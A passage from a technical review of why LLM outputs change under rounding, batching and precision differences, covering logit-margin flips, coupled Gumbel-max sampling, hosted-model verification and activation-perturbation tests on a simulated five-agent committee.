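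Flips are also usually swaps between leading candidates. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared requests decoded in larger batches with a reproducible reference run of the same model. In four of its five models, the reference token was one of the batched run's top two in 94% to 99% of flips and one of its top three in every flip. The fifth model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, also diverged on every prompt in Du and colleagues' test. In about 10% of its flips, the reference token was outside the top 50, which a near-tie does not easily explain. Arithmetic errors in that model may sometimes be much larger than a rounding step.

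Chu and colleagues recompute a step with reproducible kernels when its margin falls below a threshold. To make every Llama-3.1-8B output match the reference, they had to recompute 18.56% of steps, although only about 0.3% to 0.5% of steps flipped. A narrow margin is therefore useful for finding steps that might flip, even though most of the recomputed steps would not have flipped.

Changing the margins gives stronger evidence that they affect the flip rate. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with a penalty for margins below a target, and compared it with a version trained the same way without the penalty. The share of problems whose output text changed when they were run in a batch of 32 instead of alone fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. The typical size of the numerical disturbance stayed the same, so the wider margins probably explain the drop. Accuracy also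 fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%.

The penalty made flips less common, but the median margin at the remaining flips was 0.125 with and without it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cited the safe bound to set their target at twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured change. But they had measured the change in the margin, which already combines the movement of both logits, so the bound justifies only half that target. The doubled value still gave the best trade-off among those they tried.

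### What the repairs rule out

Du and colleagues tried to make the BF16 and FP16 runs match by changing how each run selected its tokens. Most of these repairs were gated, meaning they applied only at steps where the run's own margin was below 0.001, which was about 1% of steps. The table gives the share of TinyLlama prompts on which the two runs produced identical text.

| Change to decoding | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
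|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 36% | 30% |
| Round logits to multiples of 0.001 (gated) | 41% | 36% | 30% |
| Recompute the top 8 logits in FP32 (gated) | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Recompute all logits in FP32 (gated) | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Recompute all logits in FP32 at every step | 60% | 56% | 54% |
| Do all the model's arithmetic in FP32 | 88% | 88% | 89% |

The **integer rounding** repair converts each logit to a whole number of thousandths and breaks ties in favor of the lower-numbered token. It tests whether the runs disagree only because of how the program compares nearly equal values. It had no effect, and the example with P and Q shows why. In BF16, both logits are 20 before and after rounding, so the same token wins the tie. In FP16, they are 0.047 apart, so the gate does not open. A shared tie-breaking rule cannot help when only one run has a tie. The result is weak evidence about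 coarser rounding, because 0.001 is far smaller than the typical logit change of 0.026.

Multiplying every logit by the same constant had no effect either, because it scales the margin and the numerical changes by the same factor.

FP32 recomputation at narrow margins recalculates the logits in FP32 from the unchanged hidden state. In the example, the BF16 run would recover values close to 20.06 and 20.01 and pick P, as the FP16 run does. The rise from 41% to 63% on GSM8K shows that in many cases the BF16 and FP16 hidden states still gave the same token the highest logit, but the BF16 logits were too coarse to show it. On a larger set of 300 problems, the gain was smaller, at 16.4 percentage points. Recomputing only the top two logits worked as well as recomputing all 32,000, so lower-ranked tokens play no important role in the flips that this method repairs.

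The gate appears to open almost only at exact ties. Unequal BF16 logits above 2 are at least 0.0156 apart, so their margin cannot be between 0 and 0.001. Consistent with this, the gate opened at the first divergence in 30 prompts, and the same number had a margin of exactly zero. The spacing would also explain why Du and colleagues got the same agreement with any threshold from 0.0001 to 0.01.

Du and colleagues argue that FP32 recomputation at every step works less well than the gated version because it changes logits at steps where the runs already agreed, which can cause new flips. The difference of three prompts in 100 on GSM8K is too small to establish by itself that gating works better, although the other two benchmarks also favour gating. On a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the gain over 200 prompts was 2.5 percentage points with recomputation at every step and 6.5 with gating.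 Extending the FP32 calculation from the output layer to the normalisation step just before it did more damage, reducing TinyLlama's agreement from 63% to 44%.

Higher precision reduced agreement only when it was applied to part of the calculation. Doing all of the arithmetic in FP32 gave the best agreement in the table, but took 38% longer. About 12% of prompts still diverged because the two runs used slightly different weights, one set stored in BF16 and the other in FP16.

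### Where in the model the difference arises

Du and colleagues attribute most of the numerical change to the output layer. They roughly estimate its share at 97.6%, based on the number of layers and the size of the hidden state. To support this, they apply the output layer to the hidden states at earlier layers to find the top token at each one. On TinyLlama prompts where the outputs diverged, BF16 and FP16 agreed on the top token at least 93% of the time at the earlier layers they list, but only 76% of the time at the final layer.

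In their other experiments, the earlier layers played a larger role. They took 34 prompts where the flip recurred when they recalculated the step from scratch, replaced the BF16 hidden state at one point with the FP16 one, and let the BF16 calculation continue. Replacing it at one of the earlier layers tested produced the FP16 token in roughly a third of cases on average, while replacing it just before the output layer did so in 71%. The output layer still used BF16 in these tests, so its own rounding cannot have been the sole cause of those flips. FP32 recomputation can still repair them if the two hidden states favour the same token once the logits are precise enough.

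Small errors from earlier tokens, carried in the key-value cache, can also cause a later flip. In 25 of the 59 diverging prompts, the two formats agreed when Du and colleagues recalculated the step without the caches that each run had built up. When they gave the BF16 model the FP16 run's cache, it switched to the FP16 token in 47.5% of the diverging prompts.

### Where the repair stops working

In 29 of the 100 GSM8K prompts, TinyLlama's runs diverged at a margin of 0.001 or more, so the gate did not open. These margins, which Du and colleagues call "decisive", are wide only compared with the gate. In a separate analysis, they found a mean margin of 0.015 at the first divergence across diverging prompts. If about half of those margins were zero, the rest averaged about 0.03, close to the typical shift of 0.037 between two logits. These flips are consistent with the flip condition, and most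 are probably still near-ties. By subtraction, about 20 of the 29 depended on the cache.

Eight of the 30 prompts where the gate did open still diverged, which leaves 37 of 100 without exact agreement.

In a test on TinyLlama, the gain also shrank as the batch grew, from 17 percentage points at batch size 1 to 7 at sizes 2 and 4 and zero at size 8. The hidden states at batch sizes 1 and 8 were only about as far apart as those in BF16 and FP16, so larger errors do not seem to be the reason. Du and colleagues suggest that batching puts the run on a third path that recomputation cannot reconcile with the other two, but they did not test this directly.

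FP8 is an 8-bit format, and the version tested has only three mantissa bits. When every linear layer of TinyLlama used it, 90% of prompts diverged from BF16, and the repair raised agreement by one percentage point, even with a much wider gate. When only the output layer used FP8, a gate of 0.25 raised agreement from 30% to 100%. The results differ because calculating the output layer in FP32 gives both runs the same logits if their hidden states are the same, but preserves the difference if the hidden states already differ substantially.

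The results also depend on the hardware. TinyLlama gained 22 percentage points on the A10G but 12 on an A100, while Qwen2.5-3B gained 3 on the A10G and 20 on an L4. The repair did not help the DeepSeek model, whose runs usually diverged within the first ten tokens.

### Why a margin is not a distance

A margin does not show how far the hidden state is from the point where the token would change. Let $h$ be the hidden state that enters the output layer. The gap between the top token $a$ and a rival $v$ is

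$$m_v = (w_a - w_v) \cdot h + (b_a - b_v)$$

Moving $h$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes the gap by $(w_a - w_v) \cdot \delta$. The shortest move that closes the gap points directly against $w_a - w_v$, and its length is

$$d_v = \frac{m_v}{\lVert w_a - w_v \rVert}$$

The distance therefore depends on how different the two tokens' output vectors are. Suppose B's logit is 0.1 below A's and their vectors differ by a length of 0.5. The hidden state has to move 0.2 before B's logit equals A's. If C's logit is 0.3 below A's but their vectors differ by a length of 3, a move of 0.1 is enough. C is then the nearest rival to A in activation space, even though B has the second-highest logit.

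Normalisation makes the relationship between margin and distance less direct. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) shows that if a model applies RMSNorm before the output layer, its logits depend only on the direction of the hidden state before normalisation. Doubling every number in that state leaves all the margins unchanged. However, a displacement of a given size then turns the state only about half as far, so the same margin corresponds to about twice the distance. A small displacement along the hidden state's direction changes no logits.

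The effect of a change in an earlier layer also depends on the calculation between that layer and the output. Guaranteeing that the token stays the same requires a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much that calculation can magnify a change. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), which studies image classifiers, gives the condition $m > \sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the size of the change to the input. Without a value for $L$, the margin does not show how large a change is safe, and if $L$ is large, the guarantee covers only tiny changes.

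The direction of a change can matter more than its size. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai shifted hidden states at the same positions by equal amounts in two opposite directions, one chosen to reduce the margin and the other to increase it. The text changed within ten tokens in 43.3% of trials with the first direction and 2.5% with the second.

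## Comparing sampled runs that share a seed

The flip condition specifies when a perturbation changes a greedy token. Sampled text varies even when the model and its arithmetic stay the same, so the effect of a perturbation is harder to separate from the randomness of sampling.

### What independent seeds hide

Suppose a perturbation moves the logits in the three-token example from 2.0, 1.9 and 0 to 1.94, 1.96 and 0. B gains 0.12 on A, which is more than the margin of 0.1, so greedy decoding now picks B every time. The probabilities barely change: A goes from 0.490 to 0.462, B goes from 0.444 to 0.471, and C stays at 0.066.

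Two runs with independent seeds pick different tokens 55.9% of the time when neither run has the perturbation and 56.0% of the time when one does. An evaluator would need roughly a million pairs of draws in each condition to tell these rates apart. Counting how often each version picks A requires fewer draws, but it still takes about 2,500 per version before the drop of 2.8 percentage points reaches twice its standard error.

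Coupled runs are two sampled runs that use the same random draws at each position. They produce the same text if nothing else differs, so when one run is perturbed, any difference between them must come from the perturbation. In this example, the runs pick different tokens about 3% of the time, and 100 pairs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference.

| Decoding | Both runs unperturbed | One run perturbed |
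|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% differ | 100% differ |
| Sampled, independent seeds | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Sampled, coupled | 0% | 3.0% |

### The Gumbel-max method

The 3% figure assumes a particular sampler, Gumbel-max, which works as follows:

1. For every token in the vocabulary, draw a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and turn it into a noise value $g = -\ln(-\ln u)$. These values follow the Gumbel distribution, and 98% of them lie between −1.5 and 4.6.
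2. Add each token's noise to its log-probability.
3. Pick the token with the largest total.
4. In the second run, add the same noise values to the perturbed log-probabilities and again pick the largest.

At $T=1$, a token's logit and log-probability differ by the same amount for every token, so adding the noise to the logits selects the same token as adding it to the log-probabilities. At other temperatures, the sampler multiplies the noise by $T$ before adding it to the logits.

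Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, restate the standard theorem that this procedure picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. Each coupled run, taken alone, is therefore an ordinary sample from its model. Here are three possible draws for the example:

| Noise for A, B, C | First run's scores | Picks | Perturbed run's scores | Picks |
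|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, −0.30, 1.20 | 2.50, 1.60, 1.20 | A | 2.44, 1.66, 1.20 | A |
| 0.30, 0.35, −0.40 | 2.30, 2.25, −0.40 | A | 2.24, 2.31, −0.40 | B |
| −0.20, 0.90, 0.10 | 1.80, 2.80, 0.10 | B | 1.74, 2.86, 0.10 | B |

The flip condition carries over with the noised scores in place of the logits. If $a$ is the first run's winner, the second run picks another token exactly when, for some rival $v$,

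$$\Delta z(v) - \Delta z(a) > \bigl[z(a) + T g(a)\bigr] - \bigl[z(v) + T g(v)\bigr]$$

The noise changes the right-hand side with every draw, so a small change to nearly tied logits usually leaves the coupled token the same. In the second row above, A leads by only 0.05 and loses its place, while in the first it leads by 0.90 and keeps it. Noise can also bring two tokens close together when their logits are far apart. If two tokens have logits 5 apart and the gap shrinks by 0.12, the greedy token never changes, but the coupled token changes about once in 1,200 draws.

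A coupled run can also switch only to a token whose logit rose relative to the original winner's. Here, the run can switch from A to B but never from B to A. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024). They applied the method to language models to ask how a story would have continued if the model had named its heroine Captain Maeve instead of Captain Lyra. Their program changes the name, then regenerates the text after it with the original noise.

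Chatzi and colleagues store the generator's state at every position instead of restarting it from the same seed. The edited text becomes part of the input, so after a restart the first new token would get the noise originally used for the first token of the story.

Ravfogel and colleagues independently developed the same idea to find out how a given text would have read if the model's internals had been different. In GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, they found that changes aimed at one behaviour had side effects. For example, changing how a model handled gender also altered unrelated completions. With independent seeds, such side effects would be hard to tell from ordinary variation in a single text.

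### What the difference rate says about the distributions

The total variation (TV) distance measures how far apart two distributions are. For probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$ it is

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

This equals the total probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, 0.028 moves from A to the other tokens, so the distance is 0.028, or 2.8%.

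The probability that two runs produce different outputs is at least the total variation distance between their output distributions (the coupling inequality).

1. Let $S$ be the set of outputs that are more likely in the first run than in the second. In the example, $S$ contains only A.
2. The chance that $X$ is in $S$ exceeds the chance that $Y$ is in $S$ by exactly the TV distance, because that distance is the sum of those excesses.
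3. Whenever $X$ is in $S$, either $Y$ is in $S$ too or the outputs differ. So $P(X \in S) \le P(Y \in S) + P(X \ne Y)$.
4. Subtracting $P(Y \in S)$ from both sides gives $TV \le P(X \ne Y)$.

The proof doesn't depend on how the two runs' random draws are related, so it covers independent seeds as well as coupled ones. If two runs rarely differ, their distributions must be close, but the distributions may also be close or even identical when the runs differ often. The two unperturbed runs, for example, have identical distributions and differ 55.9% of the time.

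The same argument applies to any outcome, such as a refusal. The two refusal rates cannot differ by more than the share of pairs in which exactly one run refuses, and that share cannot exceed the share of pairs whose texts differ. Suppose the texts differ in 40 of 1,000 coupled pairs, and that only the first run refuses in 6 of those pairs and only the second refuses in 4. The perturbation then changed the observed refusal rate by 0.2 percentage points. An evaluator who knew only that 40 texts differed could conclude that the change was at most 4 points, apart from sampling error in the 1,000 pairs.

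Greedy decoding also satisfies the inequality, but unhelpfully, because each greedy run puts all its probability on one token. After a flip, the TV distance between the two greedy outputs is therefore 100%, even though the distance between the model's own distributions is still 2.8%.

### How often coupled runs agree

Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, give an exact formula for the chance that Gumbel-max picks the same token in both runs:

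$$P(\text{same token}) = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sum_j \max\left(\frac{p_j}{p_i}, \frac{q_j}{q_i}\right)}$$

The outer sum covers tokens with a positive probability in both runs. The formula is easier to derive from an equivalent method, in which each token gets a random waiting time $E_i = -\ln u_i$ and the token with the smallest $E_i/p_i$ is sampled. Token $i$ is sampled in both runs if every other token's $E_j$ is larger than $E_i$ times the larger of $p_j/p_i$ and $q_j/q_i$. Since $E_j$ exceeds any $x \ge 0$ with probability $e^{-x}$, multiplying these probabilities over the other tokens and averaging over $E_i$ gives the term for token $i$.

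In the example, the terms for A, B and C are 0.462, 0.444 and 0.065. They add up to 0.970, so the coupled runs differ 3.0% of the time.

The agreement formula also implies an upper limit on disagreement at a single step:

$$TV \le P(\text{different tokens}) \le \frac{2\,TV}{1+TV}$$

In the example, the limits are 2.8% and 5.5%. *Parallel Sampling via Counting* (2024) notes that a pairing designed with knowledge of both distributions can reach the lower limit. Gumbel-max doesn't require that knowledge, so two separate runs can use it while sharing only a seed. Daliri and colleagues prove that no method without that knowledge can guarantee a better upper limit for every pair of distributions. They also found that Gumbel-max often came close to the best possible agreement on real next-token distributions.

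At a single step, frequent differences between coupled runs show that the distributions have moved, but this does not extend to whole texts. Suppose a model repeats the three-token step 100 times, with the same logits whatever it has already written. The chance that coupled runs differ somewhere is $1 - 0.970^{100}$, about 95%. But the unperturbed model writes about 49 As per text, give or take 5, and the perturbed one about 46, so their texts are hard to tell apart. The TV distance between the two distributions over whole texts is about 23%, so no outcome's probability can change by more than about 23 percentage points, and most would change far less.

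### Other samplers and top-p cut-offs

The effect of sharing a seed depends on the sampler. The first section used inverse-CDF sampling, which lays the probabilities end to end and checks where a single number $u$ falls. With this sampler, the result depends on the order of the tokens. If the example's tokens are in the order A, B, C, the boundary between A and B moves from 0.490 to 0.462 and the next boundary hardly moves, so runs that share $u$ differ only 2.8% of the time. In the order A, C, B, C's probability stays the same but its interval shifts, so both boundaries move by 0.028 and the runs differ 5.6% of the time.

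With a large vocabulary, these shifts can accumulate. Suppose 100 tokens each have a probability of 1%, and a perturbation moves the first token's 1% to a new token at the end of the list. Every interval in between slides by its full width, so the two runs always pick different tokens under inverse-CDF sampling, even though the TV distance is only 1%. With Gumbel-max, they differ 2% of the time.

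A same-seed difference rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sampler. *DiFR* describes vLLM's sampler as Gumbel-max and gives Hugging Face's library as an example of inverse-CDF sampling. But *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes the default sampler in PyTorch, which underlies much of this software, as Gumbel-max. Anyone making this comparison should check the code of the version they run.

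Top-p truncation can turn a tiny change in probability into a much larger one. In the example, A and B together hold 0.93366 before the perturbation and 0.93359 after it. If $p$ is 0.9336, the first run discards C and the second keeps it. C's probability rises from zero to 6.6%, and the TV distance rises from 2.8% to 6.6%. Chatzi and colleagues point out that counterfactual stability is no longer guaranteed with top-p, or with top-k, which keeps a fixed number of tokens.

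### Measured agreement with a shared seed

The *DiFR* experiments measured same-seed agreement to check whether a company hosting a model runs it as advertised. A provider generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 chat prompts at temperature 1, with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 50. A verifier fed the finished text through a reference copy of the model on an H200 GPU and found which token that copy would have picked at each position with the same noise. The verifier always used the provider's text up to that position, so one mismatch did not cause others.

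| Provider's setup | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| A100 GPU | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Hugging Face software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| 8-bit key-value cache | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Different seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

The last row shows that real text has far fewer near-ties than the three-token example. With the wrong seed, the verifier still picked the provider's token at least three-quarters of the time, because one token usually has most of the probability.

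With the right seed, mismatches nearly disappear for the two smaller models. For Llama, the published standard deviation implies that about 0.6% to 0.7% of tokens differed in the setup that matched the reference. By the two limits above, the average TV distance between the two next-token distributions was between 0.3% and 0.7%. Top-p and top-k cut-offs accounted for few of these mismatches, since the verifier had discarded the provider's token at only 0.04% of positions.

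For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model, the paper's text reports agreement of over 98%, but two of the legitimate setups fall below that. The 95% agreement with Hugging Face software isn't due to a different sampler, because the experimenters replaced that software's sampling step with a copy of vLLM's.

This model also shows a weakness of counting differing tokens. Raising its temperature to 1.1 changed fewer tokens than moving it to an A100. But a higher temperature shifts probability towards unlikely tokens at every step, so its small effects all go in one direction. A simpler score, the average surprisal of the provider's tokens under the reference model, revealed the temperature change by rising from 0.27 to 0.29. Averaging the gaps between noised scores did not reliably distinguish the temperature change from ordinary hardware differences.

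### Comparing different models

Corvelo Benz and colleagues use coupled runs to compare models. They first consider two models that are identical, though the evaluator doesn't know this. The two give the same answers from the start if their runs share noise. With independent seeds, one copy will answer some questions correctly that the other gets wrong, and it may take many answers to establish that they are equally good.

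For models that differ, let $R$ and $R'$ be their scores on a question. The paper shows that

$$\text{Var}_{\text{independent}}(R - R') = \text{Var}_{\text{coupled}}(R - R') + 2\,\text{Cov}_{\text{coupled}}(R, R')$$

If the same noise tends to help or hurt both models, the covariance of their scores is positive and coupling reduces the variance of the comparison. The average difference in scores stays the same, because coupling only changes which outputs get paired. On three benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, coupling reduced the number of samples needed to reach the same conclusions by up to 75%. The theory guarantees a reduction only in restricted cases, such as one-token answers from sufficiently similar models. The method also assumes that the models share a vocabulary.

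Coupling can change the result itself when a judge compares two models' answers directly. Suppose the identical copies are each right half the time. Each copy beats the other in a quarter of comparisons when the seeds are independent, but every comparison is a tie when the runs are coupled. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that with more than two models, the two methods can produce different rankings even with unlimited samples. They suggest that a model's apparent advantage in existing rankings may therefore not be genuine, though that depends on what the ranking is for. A person who asks two chatbots the same question gets independent draws, so the independent win rate correctly describes that person's experience. The coupled win rate is better for isolating differences between the models.

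### Seeds and temperatures on hosted models

Two runs with the same seed are coupled only if the server generates the same noise from it at the same positions. *DiFR* recommends that providers accept a seed with each request and either publish their sampling procedure or adopt a standard one. OpenAI promises only a best effort to make seeded outputs reproducible, and even on an open-source server, other requests in the same batch can change them.

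An evaluator can check whether a seed works by sending pairs of requests that are identical except that some pairs use two different seeds. If the same-seed pairs differ as often as the others, the seed has no detectable effect and the runs are independent for practical purposes. The coupling inequality still holds, so a low difference rate would be good evidence that two distributions are close, but a high rate would no longer be informative.

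The temperature setting needs a similar check, because a host may ignore it. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) sent graduate economics problems to 38 models at temperature zero through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards each request to a company hosting the model. Over five identical calls, the final answer changed 0.6 to 0.7 times on average. Rounding, switching between hosts, or a host ignoring the temperature setting could each explain this, and the experiment was not designed to separate these causes. A researcher can test the setting by asking a question with several plausible answers many times at temperature zero and again at 1. If the answers are equally varied, the setting probably has no effect.

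Some differences between hosts come from the input the model receives, not from sampling or rounding. *DiFR* compared five public services running Llama 3.1 8B with its own copy of the model, using 2,000 prompts at temperature zero. Two of the services that diverged most from that copy, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older chat template with a different system prompt (standing instructions that the server adds to the user's text). This probably accounts for much of their divergence.

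## Perturbing activations on purpose to test stability

Rounding noise reaches every layer at every step, and nobody chooses its size or direction, so it is hard to tell how much disturbance would have changed a given token. A researcher who injects noise can choose its location, size and direction.

### The injection procedure

The test needs a model whose hidden states the researcher can read and overwrite.

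1. Record a reference run, including the tokens and the margin at each position.
2. Replay it with a perturbation of zero, using the same code that will later inject the real ones. Go on only if every token matches.
3. Choose the positions to test from the reference run, before injecting anything. Some should have narrow margins and some wide ones, as controls.
4. At one chosen position and layer, replace the hidden state $h$ with $h + \epsilon \lVert h \rVert v$, where $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length (norm) of $h$, $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $\epsilon$ is the dose.
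5. Let the model decode on undisturbed, and record the first divergence from the reference run.

Scaling the perturbation by the state's norm makes doses comparable between positions, because a dose of 0.1 always moves the state by a tenth of its length. If the perturbation direction $v$ is at right angles to the state $h$, a dose of 0.01 turns the state by about 0.6 degrees, a dose of 0.3 by about 17 degrees, and a dose of 1.0 by 45 degrees.

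Rounding can erase very small doses if the model keeps its hidden states in BF16. A dose of 0.001 in a random direction changes a typical entry in the state by about 0.1%, but neighbouring BF16 values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so many entries would round back to their old values.

Step 2 is hard to pass. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tested a common shortcut, cutting a finished text at a low-margin token and feeding the first part back in as a new prompt. The text is the same, but the model processes it all together instead of token by token, which groups the sums differently. In the main test, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, greedy continuations from the re-fed text differed within 32 tokens from those resumed from the original key-value cache at 22.8% of positions. Resuming from the cache a second time gave a difference at 7.9%. An injection study with a baseline like that would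 count ordinary numerical noise as an effect of the injection. With batch-invariant kernels, all of Matteson's passes were identical at all 395 positions tested.

### A committee of five agents

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai applied the procedure to a simulated committee of five agents, all running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with greedy decoding. For 20 rounds, the committee discusses three designs for universal health coverage under a spending cap, and then it makes a decision. In each turn, an agent writes a message and a structured line with its preferences among the three designs, and both go into the transcript that later agents read.

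The main experiment used five calls, each a turn by one agent. The experimenters chose four of the first ten token positions in each call: the two with the narrowest margins, one with a median margin and the one with the widest. They tested each position at eight doses from 0 to 1.0, with 64 combinations of direction and sign per dose, for 10,240 trials in all. Some directions were random, some came from differences in hidden states between reworded versions of a prompt, and some were orthogonal controls. A trial "branched" if the text differed from the reference within ten tokens after the injected step.

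Low-margin positions branched in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%), and high-margin positions branched in 0 of 2,560. The 11.8% is an average over doses that differ a thousandfold, and it includes 640 trials at a dose of zero, where nothing could branch. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai also give the low-margin totals without the largest dose (270 of 4,480) and without the two largest (142 of 3,840), so the rate at each of those doses can be found by subtraction.

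| Dose | Low-margin trials | Branched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 together | 3,200 | 142 | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 640 | 128 | 20.0% |
| 1.0 | 640 | 334 | 52.2% |
| All | 5,120 | 604 | 11.8% |

The overall rate of 11.8% depends mostly on which doses the experimenters tested, so it can't be read as the chance that a low-margin token changes. Leaving out the zero-dose trials raises the rate to 13.5%, and leaving out the two largest doses as well lowers it to 4.4%. More than half of the branches came from the largest dose, which moves the hidden state by a distance equal to its own length.

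The contrast between low-margin and high-margin positions doesn't have this problem, because it appears at a single dose. At a dose of 1.0, low-margin positions branched in 52% of trials, while high-margin positions branched in none of 320.

### Pushing towards and away from the boundary

In the comparison of opposite pushes described earlier, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai pushed the hidden state along and against the gradient of the margin, which is the direction in which a small move widens the margin fastest. Pushing in the direction that reduces the margin led to branching in 156 of 360 trials (43.3%), compared with 9 of 360 (2.5%) for the direction that increases it.

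A rough calculation shows that a push in the best direction needs a much smaller dose than a random push. In the earlier example, closing a margin of 0.1 between two tokens whose output vectors differ by a length of 0.5 took a move of 0.2 in the best direction. If the hidden state has a length of 20, that is a dose of 0.01. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state has 3,584 numbers, and in that many dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{3584}$, or about 0.017, with any given direction. A random push of the same size therefore typically changes the margin about 60 times less, and half of all random pushes widen it. Ignoring normalisation, a typical random push that narrows the margin would need a dose of about 0.6 to close it.

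The measurements are consistent with this explanation. In the main experiment, the median cosine between the perturbation and the margin-reducing direction was 0.0138 in trials that branched, about what a random direction would reach by chance. It was close to zero in trials that did not branch.

The few branches in the increasing direction can occur because the gradient accounts for only the top two tokens. A large step that holds the runner-up down can still raise a third token above both.

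Shimao and Khern-am-nuai present this as a check on the mechanism and say that they expected the result. The check is even less demanding than it looks because they injected the perturbation at the last layer. *Reviser* (2026) lists 28 layers for Qwen2.5-7B, so layer 27, counting from zero, is the last. In this model family, only RMSNorm and the output matrix come after it, according to *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025). The injection can't reach the keys and values in the cache, so it either changes the token at that step or changes nothing. The experiment is in effect a test of the output layer, where the margin and the gradient together predict most of what will happen.

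Injecting a perturbation at an earlier layer would instead test whether the rest of the network absorbs or magnifies it. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) perturbed six models at an early layer, normally layer 2, and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer because the last layer behaves atypically. Perturbations had little effect until they passed a certain angle, a pattern called an activation plateau. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) had reported a similar pattern, in which small changes barely affect the output within certain regions but affect it a lot at their boundaries.

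Direction mattered in the early layers too. By one measure, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the least and most responsive directions differed by a factor of up to about 70. Directions that correspond to a recognisable concept, such as gender or wealth, had more effect than random ones. A model could therefore look stable under random noise and still be sensitive to a disturbance along such a direction.

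### What happened to the committee's decision

A branch in the text may not affect the committee. To test this, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai took 15 low-margin branches, put each changed message into the transcript and let the discussion run to round 20. As a control, they repeated the procedure 16 times without a perturbation, and every later call and the final state were identical.

All 15 branches left a lasting difference in the text. Four changed a preference or decision, and three of those ended in a different final decision.

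The paper also measures how far the committee's preferences moved from the reference over the remaining rounds. The median was 0.121 and the largest value was 0.810, while the controls that had not branched had medians of zero. Because the median is above zero, preferences must have shifted in at least eight of the 15 runs, so the count of four presumably leaves out small shifts.

The 20% rate (3 of 15) does not estimate how often a changed token changes a decision, because the experimenters selected these 15 cases for follow-up and all of them had already branched. Multiplying it by the 11.8% from the main experiment would give an even less reliable estimate, since the 11.8% depends on the dose grid.

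The health question has no correct answer, so a change in the decision does not show that the decision got worse. The study also does not show that committees are more fragile than single agents, because it did not run a matched single agent. Random perturbations that happened to produce a branch could also spread through the discussion. This suggests that once the text has changed, its later effect depends on how the other agents use it, not on what caused the change.

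### How far the committee results reach

The number of trials makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 5,120 low-margin trials come from ten positions and the 2,560 high-margin trials from five. Trials at one position share the same text and margin, so they are far from independent. The paper's 95% interval for the headline rate, 10.9% to 12.7%, ignores this, and the authors say it describes only their own grid. If the five high-margin positions were a random sample, finding no branches at any of them would still be compatible with 45% of such positions being able to branch.

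In one model in Matteson's study, counting every position separately gave a test statistic of 7.8 for the effect of re-feeding. Allowing for positions that came from the same problem reduced it to 3.5.

Repeats of the experiment make the contrast more convincing:

| Test | Low-margin positions | High-margin positions |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 604 of 5,120 (11.8%) | 0 of 2,560 |
| Content words and numbers only | 136 of 1,260 (10.8%) | 0 of 1,260 |
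| Five other policy questions | 542 of 3,640 (14.9%) | 3 of 1,820 (0.2%) |
| Smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B | 53 of 308 (17.2%) | 0 of 154 |
| Neutral agent names | 56 of 1,092 (5.1%) | 3 of 1,092 (0.3%) |

The second test addresses the concern that the wide margins in the first ten tokens belong mostly to punctuation and formatting. Low-margin positions also branched more often in all five calls of the main experiment and in all ten calls on the other policy questions. The rates are not comparable between rows because the grids differ. For example, zero-dose trials make up an eighth of the main grid but a seventh of three of the others.

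All these tests use one model family and a late layer, and neither the gradient check nor the continuation study was repeated outside the main setting.

The chosen tokens are not typical, because Shimao and Khern-am-nuai took the two with the narrowest margins of every ten, whatever those margins were. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), which studies rounding noise in a method for faster decoding, found margins of 0.25 or less at 5.6% of positions on school mathematics problems and at about 10% to 11% on two sets of science questions. Estimating a rate for ordinary text would require weighting each kind of position by how common it is.

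The doses do not match real rounding noise either, and the authors do not claim that they do. Du and colleagues measured the distance between hidden states computed under different numerical settings, relative to the length of those states. The gap between BF16 and FP16 was 0.0105 for TinyLlama and 0.0219 for Qwen2.5-3B, and the gap between batch sizes 1 and 8 was 0.0127. Real noise in those models is therefore close to the 0.01 dose, and the two doses that produced 76% of the low-margin branches are 14 to 95 times as large as the measured noise.

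The published totals don't give the rate at a dose of 0.01, but they do limit it. If the rate never falls as the dose rises, the rate at 0.01 can't exceed 7.4%, which it would reach only if all 142 branches were split equally among the 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 doses. It is probably well below that. But even an exact figure at 0.01 would not give the divergence rate of a whole text, because rounding disturbs every step and the injection disturbs only one.

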